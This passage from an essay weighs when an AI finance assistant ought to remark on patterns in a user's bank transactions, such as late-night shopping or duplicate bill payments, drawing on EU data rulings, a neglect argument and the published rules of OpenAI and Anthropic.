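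Critics of this broad reading object that almost any bank record includes transactions that could reveal something sensitive, such as a donation to a church or a payment to a clinic. If companies need explicit consent for all of these records, they may just add another box that people tick without reading. But the broad reading prevents a company from avoiding the law by keeping its inferences to itself, because looking at data, storing it and using it all count as processing. The rulings would matter for ChatGPT's and Claude's bank-linking features mainly if OpenAI and Anthropic offer them in Europe.

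### When silence is neglect

An accountant who saw a client's savings draining away and said nothing would be failing the client. The same argument can be made about an assistant:

1. The assistant has noticed a pattern.
2. The pattern threatens the user with serious harm.
3. Telling the user costs little.
4. Nobody else is going to notice.
5. Someone whom a person trusts for help should warn them of serious harm if a warning costs little and nobody else will give one.
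6. So the assistant should tell the user, and staying silent would be neglect.

The assistant has noticed that purchases cluster after 11 p.m., but it hasn't noticed a cause, such as insomnia. A duty that begins only with noticing is also odd, because a company could avoid it by having its assistant look at nothing. Not looking is no excuse, though, when the user has asked the assistant to watch something, as when Derek asks for help avoiding overdrafts and the assistant never checks his balance.

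The second step depends on whether the harm comes from the behavior itself or from its cause. Derek spends about $60 a week late at night, or roughly $3,100 a year. If he can easily afford that, any serious harm has to come from whatever keeps him awake, and the assistant doesn't know what that is. If the spending will leave him unable to pay his rent in March, the harm is serious whether the cause is depression or midnight sales. The assistant should then warn him about the rent, which it can do without mentioning how late he spends the money.

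Telling people takes the company little effort, but the users bear the consequences of mistakes, and a warning about low mood would be wrong for most users with a night cluster. Users who get used to dismissing remarks about their habits may also dismiss the warning about the rent.

The claim that nobody else will notice is weak in Derek's case, because he knows that he shops at night and regrets it most mornings. It is much stronger for someone who lives alone and has begun paying the gas bill twice a month. That person may not remember the first payment, and no relative sees the account. The cause could be failing memory, a payment page that froze, or a second property. The assistant can say, "You've paid the gas company twice this month. Did you mean to?" This is useful in all three cases and doesn't require guessing about the person's memory.

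If the double payments continue for months, asking the user about them may no longer be enough. But telling the user's daughter would betray a confidence, and the payments may be for a second property. US brokerage firms deal with this problem by asking customers to name a trusted contact in advance. An assistant could do the same and let the user decide what it may tell that person.

The fifth step needs an exception for people who have said they don't want such remarks, at least when they can reasonably choose to risk the harm. With that exception, the argument makes a good case for speaking up about serious harm that shows in the record itself, but a poor one for telling people what might be wrong with them.

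### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The Model Spec is OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 edition gives each rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override a root rule during a conversation. Developers and users can override a user-level rule explicitly, and even hints from the context or the user's history can override a guideline.

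OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 revision clarified rules for teenagers and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes list no changes to the rules discussed here, though both revisions included small edits.

| Rule in the October 2025 edition | Level | What it suggests in the night-purchase example |
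|---|---|---|
| Don't make personal comments that the user didn't ask for | Guideline | Don't bring up late shopping when the user asks about the weather |
| Briefly point out conflicts with the user's long-term goals | Guideline | Mention the user's savings goal when they ask for help buying something at midnight |
| Don't mislead users by leaving out important information, or pursue goals covertly | User | Don't cut the nurse's allowance because of a hidden guess |
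| Stay within the scope the user agreed to | Root | Don't hold purchases without permission, even for the user's own good |
| Try to prevent imminent real-world harm | Root | Probably nothing, since late shopping rarely puts anyone in immediate danger |

OpenAI illustrates the last rule with a user who is cooking on a video call and walks away from a lit stove. The assistant should say nothing then, because a warning would be premature, but it should speak up once dark smoke rises from the pan. This fits the argument about neglect, since the assistant waits until the danger itself is visible. But OpenAI's instruction to interject on video covers only imminent injury or death, so it doesn't apply to a debt that builds up over a year.

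When someone's life may be at risk, OpenAI wants the assistant to respond to much weaker signs. If a user writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope, the assistant should express concern instead of naming a store. The user may need the rope to move house, but OpenAI accepts the risk of misjudging this. In an example closer to Derek's case, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels "closer to universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The assistant should suggest rest and talking to someone instead of listing flights. In both examples the users describe their own situation in the conversation, but Derek's assistant would have only his transactions.

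The rule about long-term goals is the most likely to prompt a remark about Derek's shopping. In OpenAI's example, a user who has said that saving for a home is a top priority later asks for a resignation letter so they can quit their job tomorrow. The assistant should bring up the home before drafting the letter. The user stated that goal, but OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume by default that people's long-term goals include self-improvement. An assistant could take this as a reason to comment on midnight shopping to someone who never mentioned wanting to cut down. Once the user understands the concern, the assistant has to respect their decision.

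OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasizing them selectively. The assistant also may not pursue revenue for OpenAI. If a user asks about upgrading and says that money is tight, the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough. However, the ban on pursuing revenue names only OpenAI and other providers of language models, so it doesn't clearly cover a store that builds a shopping assistant on OpenAI's models. The store can tell its assistant to promote only the store's products. It can also explicitly override the rule against misleading users, although OpenAI's separate usage policies may forbid what the store then does. OpenAI's general principles rule out manipulation, but it's unclear from them whether timing an offer for a sleepless customer counts.

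The Model Spec's privacy rule concerns requests for private information about people, such as a mayor's personal phone number, and doesn't address what the assistant may conclude about its own user. In conversations about mental health, the assistant should avoid diagnosing users or pretending to know what they are going through. That rules out telling Derek he shops because he is depressed, but it doesn't clearly stop the assistant from assuming it.

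The companies' statements about memory in their finance features also leave unclear whether ChatGPT's financial memories may include conclusions it has drawn, such as "shops when low," as well as details the user has shared. If Era is right that Claude's memory leaves out finance chats, it wouldn't store such conclusions from those chats.

Anthropic relies more on judgment than on specific rules. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's January 2026 constitution as teaching Claude how to think, not just what to do. Anthropic says the constitution explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, and offers advice on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information. An assistant that suspects insomnia behind someone's shopping faces that trade-off. Claude can use judgment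 to consider details that no rule covers, like the nurse's shifts, but users can't easily tell beforehand what it will bring up.

Specific rules don't make an assistant fully predictable either. OpenAI tells its assistant to do nothing when two root rules conflict, but the rule against personal comments and the rule about long-term goals are both guidelines, and OpenAI doesn't rank them. What counts as asking for a comment is also unclear. A user who asks "Does anything look off?" invites remarks about the account, but perhaps not about their habits. With a daily briefing, the user has asked to hear from the assistant without saying about what.
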